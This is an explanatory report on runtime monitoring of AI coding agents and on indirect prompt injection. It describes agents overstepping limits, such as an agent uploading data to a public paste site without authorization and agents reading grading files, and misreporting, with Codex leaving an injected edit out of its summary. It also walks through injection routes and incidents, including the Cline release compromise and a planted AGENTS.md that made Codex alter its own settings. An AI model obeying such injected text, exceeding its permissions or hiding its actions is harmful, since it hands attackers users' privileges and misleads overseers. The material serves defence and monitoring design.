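# Runtime monitoring of AI agents that execute commands, and what prompt injection can do through them

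## What an agent does when it runs a command

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can request actions and read their results. While a chatbot returns text for a person to read, an agent with command-line access can also install software, edit source code or publish a package, often on a developer's own machine. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Runtime monitoring means watching such an agent's actions as they happen to notice, and if possible stop, the ones its user never wanted.

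According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, and other code carries it out and returns the result, so the model never acts on the machine directly. The request is called a tool call, and the code that executes it, an ordinary program around the model, is called the harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex handles a request. The harness assembles a prompt from its own instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's message. The model responds with either a tool call or a final message. If it responds with a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

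The growing prompt is the model's context. It has a maximum length, and when a long task approaches the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. An operator who wants the full trajectory, meaning every message, tool call and result of one task in order, therefore has to store it outside the context.

Bolin also points out that an agent's main output is often the code it has changed on disk, rather than what it tells the user. A side effect is any change or transfer that a tool call causes outside the conversation, such as writing a file, starting a process or sending data. Some side effects are easy to reverse, but others are not. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) list commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish among the threats that a harness has to handle.

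The reach of a command's side effects depends on the agent's execution privileges, meaning the files its processes may open, the credentials they may use, and the networks and services they may contact. On a personal machine, these are typically the user's own privileges. A sandbox narrows them by limiting what commands can reach, but it may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside services to agents, have to enforce their own limits.

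### One request at four levels

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "run the tests" in a JavaScript project. The model produces a tool call for the shell command `npm test`, perhaps with a working directory and a time limit. Anthropic describes a similar session in its documentation of the agent loop, in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests `npm test`, gets back three failures, opens two files, edits one of them and runs the command again, and this time the tests pass.

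When an agent runs `npm test`, npm, a package manager for JavaScript, looks up the commands to run in the project's `package.json` file. As npm's *scripts* page documents, it searches for entries named `pretest`, `test` and `posttest`, and on Linux and macOS it passes each line it finds to the system shell. Whoever last edited that file therefore chose what `npm test` runs. npm has a setting to ignore such scripts, but according to Debian's *npm-test* manual page, the setting only skips the `pretest` and `posttest` lines here, and the `test` line still runs.

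The shell then starts a test runner such as Jest, which spawns a pool of worker processes. The default size of the pool depends on the number of processor cores. By now the harness has started a shell, which started npm, which started another shell, which started Jest, which started its workers. These processes form a process tree, in which each process is a child of the one that launched it. Children normally inherit their parent's privileges, so a worker at the bottom of the tree can usually open whatever the agent could.

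A test command in a Python project can similarly load code that it doesn't mention. At startup, the test runner pytest loads installed third-party plugins and files named `conftest.py` in the test directories and the directories above them, according to pytest's *Writing plugins* guide.

A process has to go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. It does this by making a system call, which Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page defines as the basic interface between an application and the Linux kernel. A routine test run makes many system calls as it opens the source files and the libraries they depend on, writes temporary files and maybe a coverage report, and possibly connects to a local test database.

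An observer can stand at any of these levels, and each position has its own blind spots.

| Level | In the example | What an observer sees | What the observer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's words | "Run the tests" | The purpose of the task | Everything done in its name, apart from the closing message |
| The tool call | `npm test`, then its printed output | What the model requested and what it read back | The lines in `package.json`, and any file or server that the output does not mention |
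| The processes | npm, shells, Jest, its workers | Which programs ran, with what arguments, and which process started which | What a program does internally, and why the agent wanted it |
| Files and connections | Source files read, a report written, a database contacted | Each file opened and each address contacted | The purpose, and often the content of what moved |

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) measured some of the effects that a tool call doesn't show. The system runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and all its descendant processes. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated entries in a bibliography. A single action, a few lines of inline code, made 35 connections to a citation database to look up seven titles. The records also showed that a search script that failed because of a missing dependency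 had not contacted any server.

They also constructed a malicious case by altering a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. One of the skill's scripts now stole credentials before doing its advertised job. The trajectory showed one tool call that exited successfully, but the system calls showed a program opening the user's private SSH key and then connecting to an outside server.

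Results are an even weaker guide to what an agent did than its tool calls. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 benchmark tasks three times each with three models, and looked at the tasks on which every run passed its tests. In 18% of these cases the agent also did things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it read the files used for grading.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that monitoring system calls alone is close to useless, because such events are "meaningless noise" without the instructions that preceded them. They imagine an agent with a refactoring job that reads a malicious web page and inserts a backdoor into the code. The tool-call log shows that a script ran successfully. The system-call log shows a shell process writing to a file, which an ordinary refactoring job would also do.

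Some actions are wrong for nearly any task, and a single system call is enough to reveal them. For example, a test run should not open a private SSH key, whatever the user asked for. Bühler and colleagues base their security rules on this kind of prohibition. Such rules do little to detect a harmful edit to a file that the agent was supposed to edit. To recognize that, an observer needs to know what the user asked for and what the model had read, as Zheng and colleagues argue. A monitor therefore has to trace each file access and connection back through the process tree to a tool call, and link that tool call to what came before it.

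Some of an agent's work happens outside the user's machine. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and a code-execution service, on its own servers, so a recorder on the user's machine can't capture those processes, and the only information about them is what the provider reports. Agents also hand tasks to other agents. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) notes that a delegated task may continue outside the local system, and that receiving updates from a remote agent does not give any control over it.

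### Instructions from somewhere else

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's text is in the user's prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material that the agent reads while working, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with establishing the indirect form in 2023. Jin and colleagues list documents, web pages, repositories, tool responses and other agents among the possible sources. Zheng and colleagues tested indirect injection on an agent whose task was to build a project. The project's README file directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server.

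Prompt injection matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, where it spoils an answer. In the agent's loop, command output goes back into the context, where the model may treat a stranger's text as a request and respond with another tool call. That call can run with the execution privileges of the person who started the task.

"Monitoring an AI system" can therefore mean monitoring the model's text, including prompts, replies and any visible reasoning, for signs of trouble, or monitoring the workload that the model drives, which consists of commands, processes, files and connections. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) observes that filters on model output typically run outside the execution loop and lack information about how a long task has developed. Some providers also now return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, so less text is available to monitor than before.

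An agent can take an unauthorized action and still give an acceptable answer, even when no attacker is involved. Bühler and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent had already retrieved the correct data locally, but its browser tool needed a web address to cite. To get one, the agent uploaded the data to a public paste site without authorization. A filter reading only the final answer would probably have found a correct figure with a citation, and would not have examined the outgoing connection used for the upload.

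Text is still the best evidence of what the user asked for and of which outside material the model read just before it acted.

### Why review beforehand is not enough

A security team can read ordinary software before anyone runs it, and can review much of an agent's setup in the same way. The tool list, permissions, sandbox settings and scripts already in the repository all exist before the agent runs, and are worth reviewing. *Agents as Software* (2026) makes the usual distinction between static analysis, which checks an agent's configuration before execution, and dynamic analysis, which monitors its behaviour during execution.

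Zheng and colleagues say that the model generates an agent's "source code" at run time from a request in natural language, so a static analyser has no finished program to examine. The commands can also vary between runs of the same task. Bühler and colleagues ran the bibliography task three times with the same agent, model and instructions. The agent never used the download program `curl` in two of the runs, but in the other it used `curl` 32 times and contacted three servers that the other runs did not, including two web search engines. All three runs passed the task's nine tests, and a reviewer who approved the agent after watching either run without `curl` would not have known about those searches.

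A familiar command can also execute different code from one run to the next. In Anthropic's example session, the agent runs `npm test`, edits a source file, and runs `npm test` again. The two tool calls look identical, but the second run includes code the model has just written. An approval based only on the command's text covers both runs.

A reviewer cannot always judge a tool call in isolation. *Agents as Software* gives the example of a shopping task with several purchases, in which each payment is acceptable but the total exceeds the user's budget. A reviewer can tell whether the next purchase is justified only by having followed the trajectory up to that point.

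A runtime monitor observes an agent's actions as they happen and may record, flag, hold or block them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) defines a strict version. The monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state that the call would produce, and lets it proceed only if a policy permits that state. Otherwise it discards the call and returns an explanation so that the model can try something else. This works well when a tool call specifies its own consequences, as a payment of a stated amount does, but a command like `npm test` doesn't specify what it will do. A decision made before such a command runs is partly a guess, so it needs to be backed by a sandbox around the processes and a record of what they do.

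The first step in building a runtime monitor is to identify every route by which text written by outsiders can reach the agent's context. The second is to list what the agent's processes can reach with their privileges, which determines the worst case. The next step is to record activity at the level of tool calls and of the operating system, where programs in the kernel can trace system calls. These records are necessary for judging an action, whether by rules, a second model or a person. The judgement must arrive in time for a response, such as holding the command, stopping the process tree or undoing the damage. The last step is to test the whole system against known attacks and ordinary work, including a few thousand harmless test runs.

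## How injected text becomes a command

Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar repository and asks a coding agent to get the project running. Many harnesses load some of the repository's text into the context at the start of a session, typically from an instruction file written for agents. The model then reads the README, which also enters the context. If an attacker has added a setup step to either file, the attacker's text is now in the same context as the developer's request.

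The model may ignore the added step or report it to the developer as suspicious. It may also treat the step as part of its task and emit a tool call to carry it out. The harness then receives a correctly formed request from its own model for a tool the developer has enabled. Depending on its settings, the harness checks the request against a list of permitted commands, prompts the developer for approval, or proceeds without a check. If the request is allowed, a shell runs the command. The output can contain further instructions, so a short injected text is enough to start a longer attack.

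The only failure in this chain is that the model treats the injected text as a request. The rest of the agent works as designed, so an injected command usually produces no crash or error message.

An injected command may also run before anything the user asked for. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, reports that Codex, when running unattended, carried out instructions from a repository's AGENTS.md file before it turned to the user's request. AGENTS.md is a common name for the instruction file that coding agents read. A monitor therefore has to be active from the start of a session.

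### Instructions and data in one sequence

A model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The operator's instructions, the user's message and a stranger's README file all feed into this same calculation, and the resulting tokens can form a tool call.

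Harnesses mark the source of each part of the context, and developers train models to give a user's message more weight than a tool result. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will always favor the user's message. No program checks whether the words in a tool result influenced the next tool call. Preventing all such influence would make the agent useless, because an agent fixing a failing test has to use the error message to decide what to do next.

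Databases can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A program can send the query and the user's input separately, and the database parses the query before it processes the input, so nothing in the input can add a second query. A language model has no comparable stage at which it finishes reading instructions and treats the rest as data.

Even a perfect record of who wrote each token would not settle which instructions an agent should follow, because users often want it to obey a file. A developer who asks an agent to follow the README temporarily gives that file some authority, without knowing what is in it. Instruction files always have this authority. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Codex and similar tools treat AGENTS.md files as trusted context by design. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* criticizes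 the AGENTS.md specification for not separating documentation from privileged instructions, so that the agent treats as policy what a developer reads as documentation.

The harness or the operating system can still enforce a boundary outside the model by refusing a command, even when injected text has led the model to request it. This refusal doesn't depend on the model recognizing the injection.

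### The same page in a chatbot and in an agent

When a chatbot without tools follows hidden instructions on a web page, the resulting bad answer does harm only if the user believes it and acts on it. With an agent that has a shell, the harness does the acting. (Chatbots that can open web addresses fall somewhere in between, because a request to an attacker's server can carry data with it.)

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent and browser. Forever Security, a company whose software monitors AI agents, made a page that displayed a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve it with one keypress. The command opened the calculator, but it could have started any program with the developer's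 full privileges. The attack did not work every time, and its success depended on the model. Cursor released a fix on October 1, 2026.

During the test the agent also worked around a restriction that had blocked its first attempt, although nothing on the page told it to. An attacker does not have to anticipate every obstacle on the victim's machine if the injected text can set a goal and the agent deals with the obstacles itself, as it would in any other task.

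### Routes in

An attacker needs a place where outsiders can write and the agent will read. For a coding agent, the most direct place is the repository. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports tests in which setup steps planted in READMEs led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. READMEs suit attackers unusually well because readers expect them to contain commands, so an extra one looks normal to a person as well.

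Instruction files are also useful to an attacker because the harness loads them automatically. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, an account of a 2026 report by the security company Check Point, describes a case in which their influence lasted across sessions. An intruder who was using Claude Code to break into Mexican government agencies met refusals at first, then put standing instructions in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's counterpart to AGENTS.md. Claude Code adopted them in every later session. Over 34 sessions, the intruder's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. The intruder was the agent's own user, so this was not indirect injection, but the harness loads a file planted by someone else in the same way.

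An attacker doesn't need write access to the repository to change these files. NVIDIA's security team built a malicious software library and showed that, once a simulated project included it, the library could write its own AGENTS.md file. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library. A malicious library can indeed already run code, but this attack puts the harmful edit in the agent's own work, where a reviewer would take it for something the developer had requested.

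Some project files can run an attacker's command without going through the model. Check Point found that a setting in a project's Claude Code configuration could start such a command as soon as the agent opened the project. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. Google Cloud describes a similar file found in circulation, a task definition for code editors that led to outside code being downloaded and run. Google's analysts linked it to a known threat actor. Because nothing needs to appear in the model's context for these attacks to work, a record of prompts and tool calls might not show the command, though a record of processes would.

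Web pages are a wider route for injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a page's owner, its contributors and outright adversaries among the people who can place instructions on it. An agent therefore can't assume that text on a reputable site is safe if the site has a comment section. The injected text can also be invisible to a person who opens the page.

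Issues and email require even less effort from an attacker. On most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, usually to report a bug, and anyone who knows an email address can write to it. An agent that sorts bug reports or answers email reads strangers' text as its main job. Rekt News' *The Stack Nobody Checked* reports one hijacking of an AI assistant through a public GitHub issue in May 2025.

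Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. When a user connects a server through the Model Context Protocol, the server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the harness places these descriptions in the prompt. Whoever runs the server therefore writes text that the model may read in every session, even if it never calls the tool. Rekt News points out that the operator can rewrite a tool after the user has approved it. Check Point found security problems in 40% of the 10,000 such servers it examined, though these were of many kinds.

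Software package documentation is the last common route, and attackers have begun to write it for agents. ReversingLabs, a company that analyses malicious software, says that the hacking group Famous Chollima uses language models to generate packages, and that these have fooled coding agents more often than people. In one case, such a package became a dependency of a cryptocurrency trading agent, and the attackers gained access to the user's wallets.

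| Route | Who can write there | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Anyone who can change the repository, and any program that has run in the folder | Usually at the start of a session |
| README and other project files | Contributors and earlier owners | When the task leads to them |
| Web pages | Site owners, contributors, commenters, intruders | When the agent searches or browses |
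| Issues and email | Nearly anyone | When the agent handles incoming reports or mail |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever operates the connected server | Whenever the harness lists the tools |
| Package documentation | Whoever publishes the package or its website | When the agent chooses or installs software |

### The llms.txt study

Package documentation can also mislead an agent when nobody has planted anything in it. In August 2026, news outlets reported on a study of llms.txt files by Pandex, an Israeli security startup. Common Crawl, an organization that archives the web, describes llms.txt as a text file that gives language models a short map of a site's pages so that they don't have to work through the full site. The file doesn't grant or block access, and crawlers don't have to read it. Software companies often include installation instructions in theirs.

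Mondo reports that the study's researchers examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 files named llms.txt or llms-full.txt. Of these, 120 contained a total of 227 risky instructions to install packages that did not exist or use web domains that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives slightly different totals of 8,565 files and 237 references. On either count, fewer than 2% of the files had the problem.

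The mistakes arose because some packages had moved or no longer existed, some names contained typing errors, and some domains had expired. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also reports names that language models had made up. Package registries such as npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, generally let anyone publish under an unclaimed name. Anyone who noticed one of these errors could therefore decide what the official instructions would install.

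Pandex claimed several of the names and published harmless packages that did nothing except contact the researchers' server when they ran. According to Tom's Hardware, the first contact came after four minutes. Mondo reports that one came from a Fortune 500 company's network within an hour, and that several dozen followed from other large companies and startups. The researchers examined the processes involved and found that the agents that started the installations included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

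These callbacks are better evidence than a laboratory test, because the agents were doing real work for people who knew nothing of the study. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the files and declined to install anything. Some security companies also automatically run newly published packages to check them for malware, so a callback within minutes of publication may not have come from an agent. The callbacks that the researchers traced to an agent's processes inside a company's network are much stronger evidence.

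One of the errors was in the llms.txt file of Clerk, which provides login systems for websites. The file included a command that referred to an unregistered npm package, and an attacker had already claimed the name and published malware under it. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports Clerk's explanation that agents that already had Clerk's plugin would have run a safe program of the same name, while others could have received the malware. It is not known whether anyone was infected.

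A similar error had spread before without any company's involvement. *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, from the security company Aikido, describes a package name that a language model invented and people copied from one skill file to another. An Aikido researcher claimed the name before an attacker could.

### Does wrong documentation count as injection?

The usual definition of prompt injection requires instructions from an attacker, so this case doesn't qualify. Clerk wrote its file in good faith, and a user who asked an agent to set up Clerk's software wanted it to follow Clerk's instructions. The attacker added no text to the agent's context and only put a package where Clerk's text pointed. A human developer who copied the command would have received the same malware. Seen this way, the problem belongs with older attacks on software supply chains, and the remedy is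 for companies to check their documentation and for registries to be more careful with names.

Xakep's account supports the opposite view, that the underlying weakness is the same, because models are poor at separating a user's commands from instructions in outside content. An agent with a shell can turn almost anything it reads into a command, and that command does the same damage whether or not the writer meant harm.

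The narrower definition is more useful to someone building a monitor, because it shows which detectors will fail. A classifier that looks for malicious instructions in the context would find none in Clerk's file. Restricting the agent to reputable sites would not help either, because the site was genuine. Xakep notes that ordinary security software has a similar problem, because a trusted program is installing a package from a trusted registry. The package itself could reveal the attack, for instance through its age, its publisher, or a connection it makes to an unfamiliar server during installation. A threat model for agents should therefore list honest mistakes in trusted text separately from injection.

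Honest mistakes may be more common in these files than deliberate manipulation. Search Engine Journal reports that when Common Crawl searched its own collection of llms.txt files for instructions aimed at manipulating language models, only ten passed its strictest test. The two studies looked at different sites and used different criteria, so the numbers 10 and 120 are not comparable. Such instructions may be rare now, but that is weak reassurance that they will stay rare. In June 2026, webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* found llms.txt files at 110 of 736 hosting companies, and no sign that any of the 110 had a control to detect changes to the file.

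### A planted file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security reported what appears to be a deliberate attack on a coding agent outside the laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the company's software had stopped an agent on a customer's computer from installing a malicious npm package. Searching for the source of the request, the researchers found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file was aimed at Codex and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. npm has since removed the package, which was part of a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

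The researchers then opened Codex in a folder with the same file and gave it unrelated tasks. Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. They say that this happened in more than 90% of attempts. They ran the actual malware only once, on an isolated virtual machine, and used a harmless substitute in the other attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command. Before the installation, a monitor could have detected that the agent had read instructions from a folder of downloaded files, or that it had edited its own configuration when no user had asked it to.

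How the file reached the folder is unknown. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* says the researchers assume a browser saved it from a compromised website. This is possible because browsers save downloads there by default and a page can start a download without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* mentions a demonstration with a harmless file, which the news site Bleeping Computer checked. The demonstration shows that this route works, but it is not evidence that the file in this case took it. The case also involves only one machine and relies on the account of a company that sells protection against such attacks. Because the software blocked the installation, nobody observed what the attacker would have done next.

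The number of people who might be exposed is easier to estimate. About half of Forever's customers have run an agent in the Downloads folder at least once, and Clubic reports that Claude Code was started from that folder more than 1,300 times. Agents open a browser in about a quarter of their sessions, so an agent could itself download the file that later misleads it.

OpenAI and Anthropic could do more here than Forever's researchers suggest. The researchers say the vendors have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. Codex already limits itself to instruction files in folders it trusts, but the Downloads folder qualifies once the user has worked there. A harness could exclude any folder that websites can write to, though this would be slightly less convenient for users.

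### How often models follow injected text

Forever also wrote a file for Claude Code, which the researchers found much harder to fool. Help Net Security reports that Claude made the harmful settings change in about 50% of attempts, while Clubic gives that figure for the entire attack. A variant that ran code within the same session succeeded in about a fifth of tests.

These figures cannot be used to rank models, because the files for Codex and Claude Code differed in content and purpose. Both figures also describe complete products, including the harness and its safeguards, so neither isolates the model's own resistance. The researchers had developed the Claude attack until it worked, so 50% is the success rate of a good attack and is weak evidence of how often the average hostile web page would succeed. The 85% for README files is likewise the highest rate across test conditions.

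The number of attempts also matters, but Help Net Security's account of Forever's tests doesn't give it. Nine successes in ten attempts and ninety in a hundred are both 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for ten attempts and from about 83% to 94% for a hundred. Comparing published rates also requires knowing whether an "attempt" is one try or a series. If a tester may revise the text a hundred times and counts a success when any version works, the rate can be far higher than the single-try rate for the same model.

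### What a low rate adds up to

Suppose developers improve a model until it follows only one injected text in 200, so that the chance of success at each exposure is p = 0.5%. An exposure here means one occasion on which the agent reads an injected text. The chance that it resists once is 1 − p, or 99.5%. If exposures are independent, the chance that it resists n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success for the attacker is

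1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each injected text has a 0.5% chance of succeeding (p = 0.005) and agents read 500 of them (n = 500), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The chance passes 50% after 139 texts. A company with a hundred developers reaches 500 when each developer's agent has read five.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 500 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
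| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |

The rate per exposure would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, to keep the risk over 500 exposures below 5%. A tester needs tens of thousands of attempts to confirm a rate that low.

The calculation covers only hostile texts, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. If one page in a thousand contained an injection, an agent would have to read about half a million pages to encounter 500 injections, and reading 500 pages would carry a risk of only about 0.25%. An agent that answers email from the public may encounter hostile text far more often than one that works in a private repository, so the two need separate estimates.

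Independence is the weaker assumption, because 500 agents running the same model will tend to react the same way to the same planted file. In the extreme case, one text in 200 always works on this model and the others never do, so 500 readings of a single text carry the same 0.5% risk as one reading. In a milder case, a company doesn't know how vulnerable its setup is, and the true success rate of an attack is equally likely to be 1% or zero. The average is still 0.5%, but the risk over 500 exposures falls to about 50%. In general, when one unknown rate applies to the whole series, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance of at least one success, because (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p.

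But this kind of correlation also means that an attack that works once will probably work on every machine with the same setup. Other departures from independence raise the risk. An attacker who learns which texts failed can improve the next one, so p rises with each attempt. Defenders can lower p again if they notice the first attempt, block its source and warn the other users, but only if something recorded the failed attempts. One success can also change the odds for everything afterwards, as with the Codex settings in Forever's test, where later sessions ran the attacker's command without reading any injected text.

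## What an injected command can reach

Once a harness starts a command, the model no longer controls it. The operating system checks every file the command opens and every connection it makes against the privileges of the process. A model might refuse to print a private key, but an installation script that it launches can read the key without the model's involvement.

According to Anthropic, the operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox on the running process, so they still apply when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

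### From one command to wider damage

In computer security, escalation often means gaining rights that an account did not have. Here it also includes any step that gives a single command a wider or longer-lasting effect. An injected command may not need new rights, because a developer's account can already do most of what an attacker wants.

Reading credentials is usually the easiest of these steps. Developers keep keys and access tokens in files in their home directory and in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. Even sandboxed commands in Claude Code can, by default, read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and the sandbox protects only the credentials that someone has listed. AWS (2026) disclosed that Kiro, its code editor with a built-in agent, had kept a login token in a file that other users and processes on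 the same machine could read.

An injected command can send a stolen secret off the machine through a web request or a domain name lookup. A lookup can carry data because the query reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw of this kind, which Anthropic fixed in June 2025. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* adds that Claude Code had allowed several lookup programs to run without approval. A monitor that records only web traffic would miss data sent through a lookup.

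An attacker may also want access that outlasts the session. A command can create a scheduled job, install a background service, or add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login. Stopping the agent's processes does not remove any of these, but each involves a write to a well-known place on the disk. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026), citing an analysis by the company WorkOS, describes a worm that spread in a similar way. The worm added settings files for agents and editors to every branch it reached, and its code ran when another developer loaded the repository.

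An agent's settings are an attractive target because they determine which commands need approval and which programs the harness starts automatically. Willison lists a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot in which injected text led the agent to edit a configuration file.

A command can also act on other services using credentials it finds or ones the operator gave the agent. GMO Flatt Security warns that Anthropic's GitHub integration uses a token with powerful permissions unless the operator supplies a different one. GitHub accepts such a token no matter who wrote the instruction, so its logs alone may not reveal an injection. An injected instruction can also reach a second agent's credentials through the first. Hyrax reports that the company Pillar Security planted instructions in a proposed code change to Google's adk-python repository, and that an agent with few privileges passed them to one with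 many. This exposed a GitHub token and a Google Cloud credential. Google has since fixed the problem.

An injected command can reach the most machines by getting into software that other people install. An attacker who can publish a new version of a package can run commands on the machine of everyone who installs it, whether or not they use an agent.

### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a Claude-based agent to triage GitHub issues by reading each new report and writing a first response. Khan (2026), who found a flaw in this arrangement, explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, that the issue's title went straight into the prompt, and that the agent could run shell commands.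 When Khan tested injected titles on a copy of the repository, the agent ran his code every time. In *Post-mortem*, the maintainers' account, Rizwan (2026) calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

The agent had few direct privileges. It ran in GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, called workflows, on temporary machines. Its GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but not change code, and the only secret it could access directly was an Anthropic API key. But workflows in the same repository can share a cache, which saves files such as downloaded dependencies for later jobs. Code running in the triage job could replace files that Cline's nightly release job would later restore. That job held the tokens for publishing Cline to npm and to two stores for editor extensions.

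Keeping nightly releases separate from production releases did not protect Cline. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release. The production release workflow required a person's approval, but anyone holding a nightly token could publish a production release without using that workflow.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and followed up several times but got no substantive reply. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) uses a public archive of GitHub activity to reconstruct what happened in the meantime. At 03:51 UTC on January 28, someone opened an issue in Cline's repository with instructions in the title. About five minutes later, they closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The instructions closely resembled tests that Khan had run in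 a public copy of the repository. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly release runs failed in an unusual way, which Khan considers a sign of a tampered cache.

Khan published his findings on February 9, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. They also tried to replace the publishing tokens but deleted the wrong npm token. An npm management page showed no active tokens, so they thought they had finished. The next day, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have valid Cline credentials. Khan forwarded the claim, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

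At 11:26 UTC on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes were a new version number and an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. StepSecurity, a company that monitors package releases, flagged the new version after 14 minutes (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). The maintainers published a clean version at 19:23. They marked the unauthorized one as deprecated at 19:30, about eight hours after its release, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

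Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads, while Khan and Rizwan give no count. The number of people affected is probably lower, because build servers and security scanners also download packages.

| Stage | Privilege used | Record it left or would have left |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens an issue | Anyone can start the triage agent | The issue's creation, which a public archive preserved after the issue was gone |
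| The agent runs the injected command | A shell on the temporary machine | The tool call, and processes that install a package and run downloaded code |
| The command alters the cache | Write access to a cache shared with release jobs | Cache entries from a job that only handles issues |
| The nightly release job restores the altered files | Access to the publishing tokens | Failed cleanup steps with no output, and a connection to an unfamiliar server |
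| Someone publishes version 2.3.0 | The right to publish under Cline's name | A registry entry showing a manual release with no proof of origin |
| Users install the new version | The privileges of whoever runs npm | One npm installation starting another |

The route from the issue to the token is the least certain part of the attack. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened, and Rizwan describes the cache stages only as something an attacker could do. Still, the injected issue and the failed release runs a few days later make this route likely. A log of the triage agent's tool calls would have captured the injected command but not the later token theft or publication, which happened in other jobs and on other services.

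StepSecurity caught the release because it was published differently from earlier ones. Likhith says the earlier releases came from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts proof of a workflow's identity instead of a stored token, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account. An old token can evidently still work while a project uses trusted publishing. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a software security company, advising maintainers to disable traditional tokens as well. Cline has now disabled them, and Rizwan says its staff must test that a revoked credential no longer works.

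The official advisory rates the severity as low, but Bargury considers the breach as severe as a breach can be. The low rating fits what the package did. Likhith warns that OpenClaw can run as a permanent background service with shell access, but Plate points out that this installation neither set up nor started the service. However, the holder of the stolen token could have published any code, which supports Bargury's view. Losing the extension tokens, which the maintainers did replace on February 9, would have been worse because the extension had 5 million installations, many of them set to update automatically. Rizwan reports that the maintainers traced every extension release from the period to an authorized run.

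### A shell from an ordinary-looking repository

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty program for AI security, demonstrated a shorter attack on a single developer. The developer asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The software stopped with an ordinary error message that recommended a setup command, and the agent ran it. A script then fetched a short text from the public records of a domain name and executed it, which gave the attacker an interactive shell with the developer's privileges. The developer's terminal showed two harmless lines about the setup.

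The attacker could then read every key in the developer's environment variables and install something that would persist after the session ended. The text was not in the repository, so inspecting the repository would not reveal it, and the attacker could change it without a new commit.

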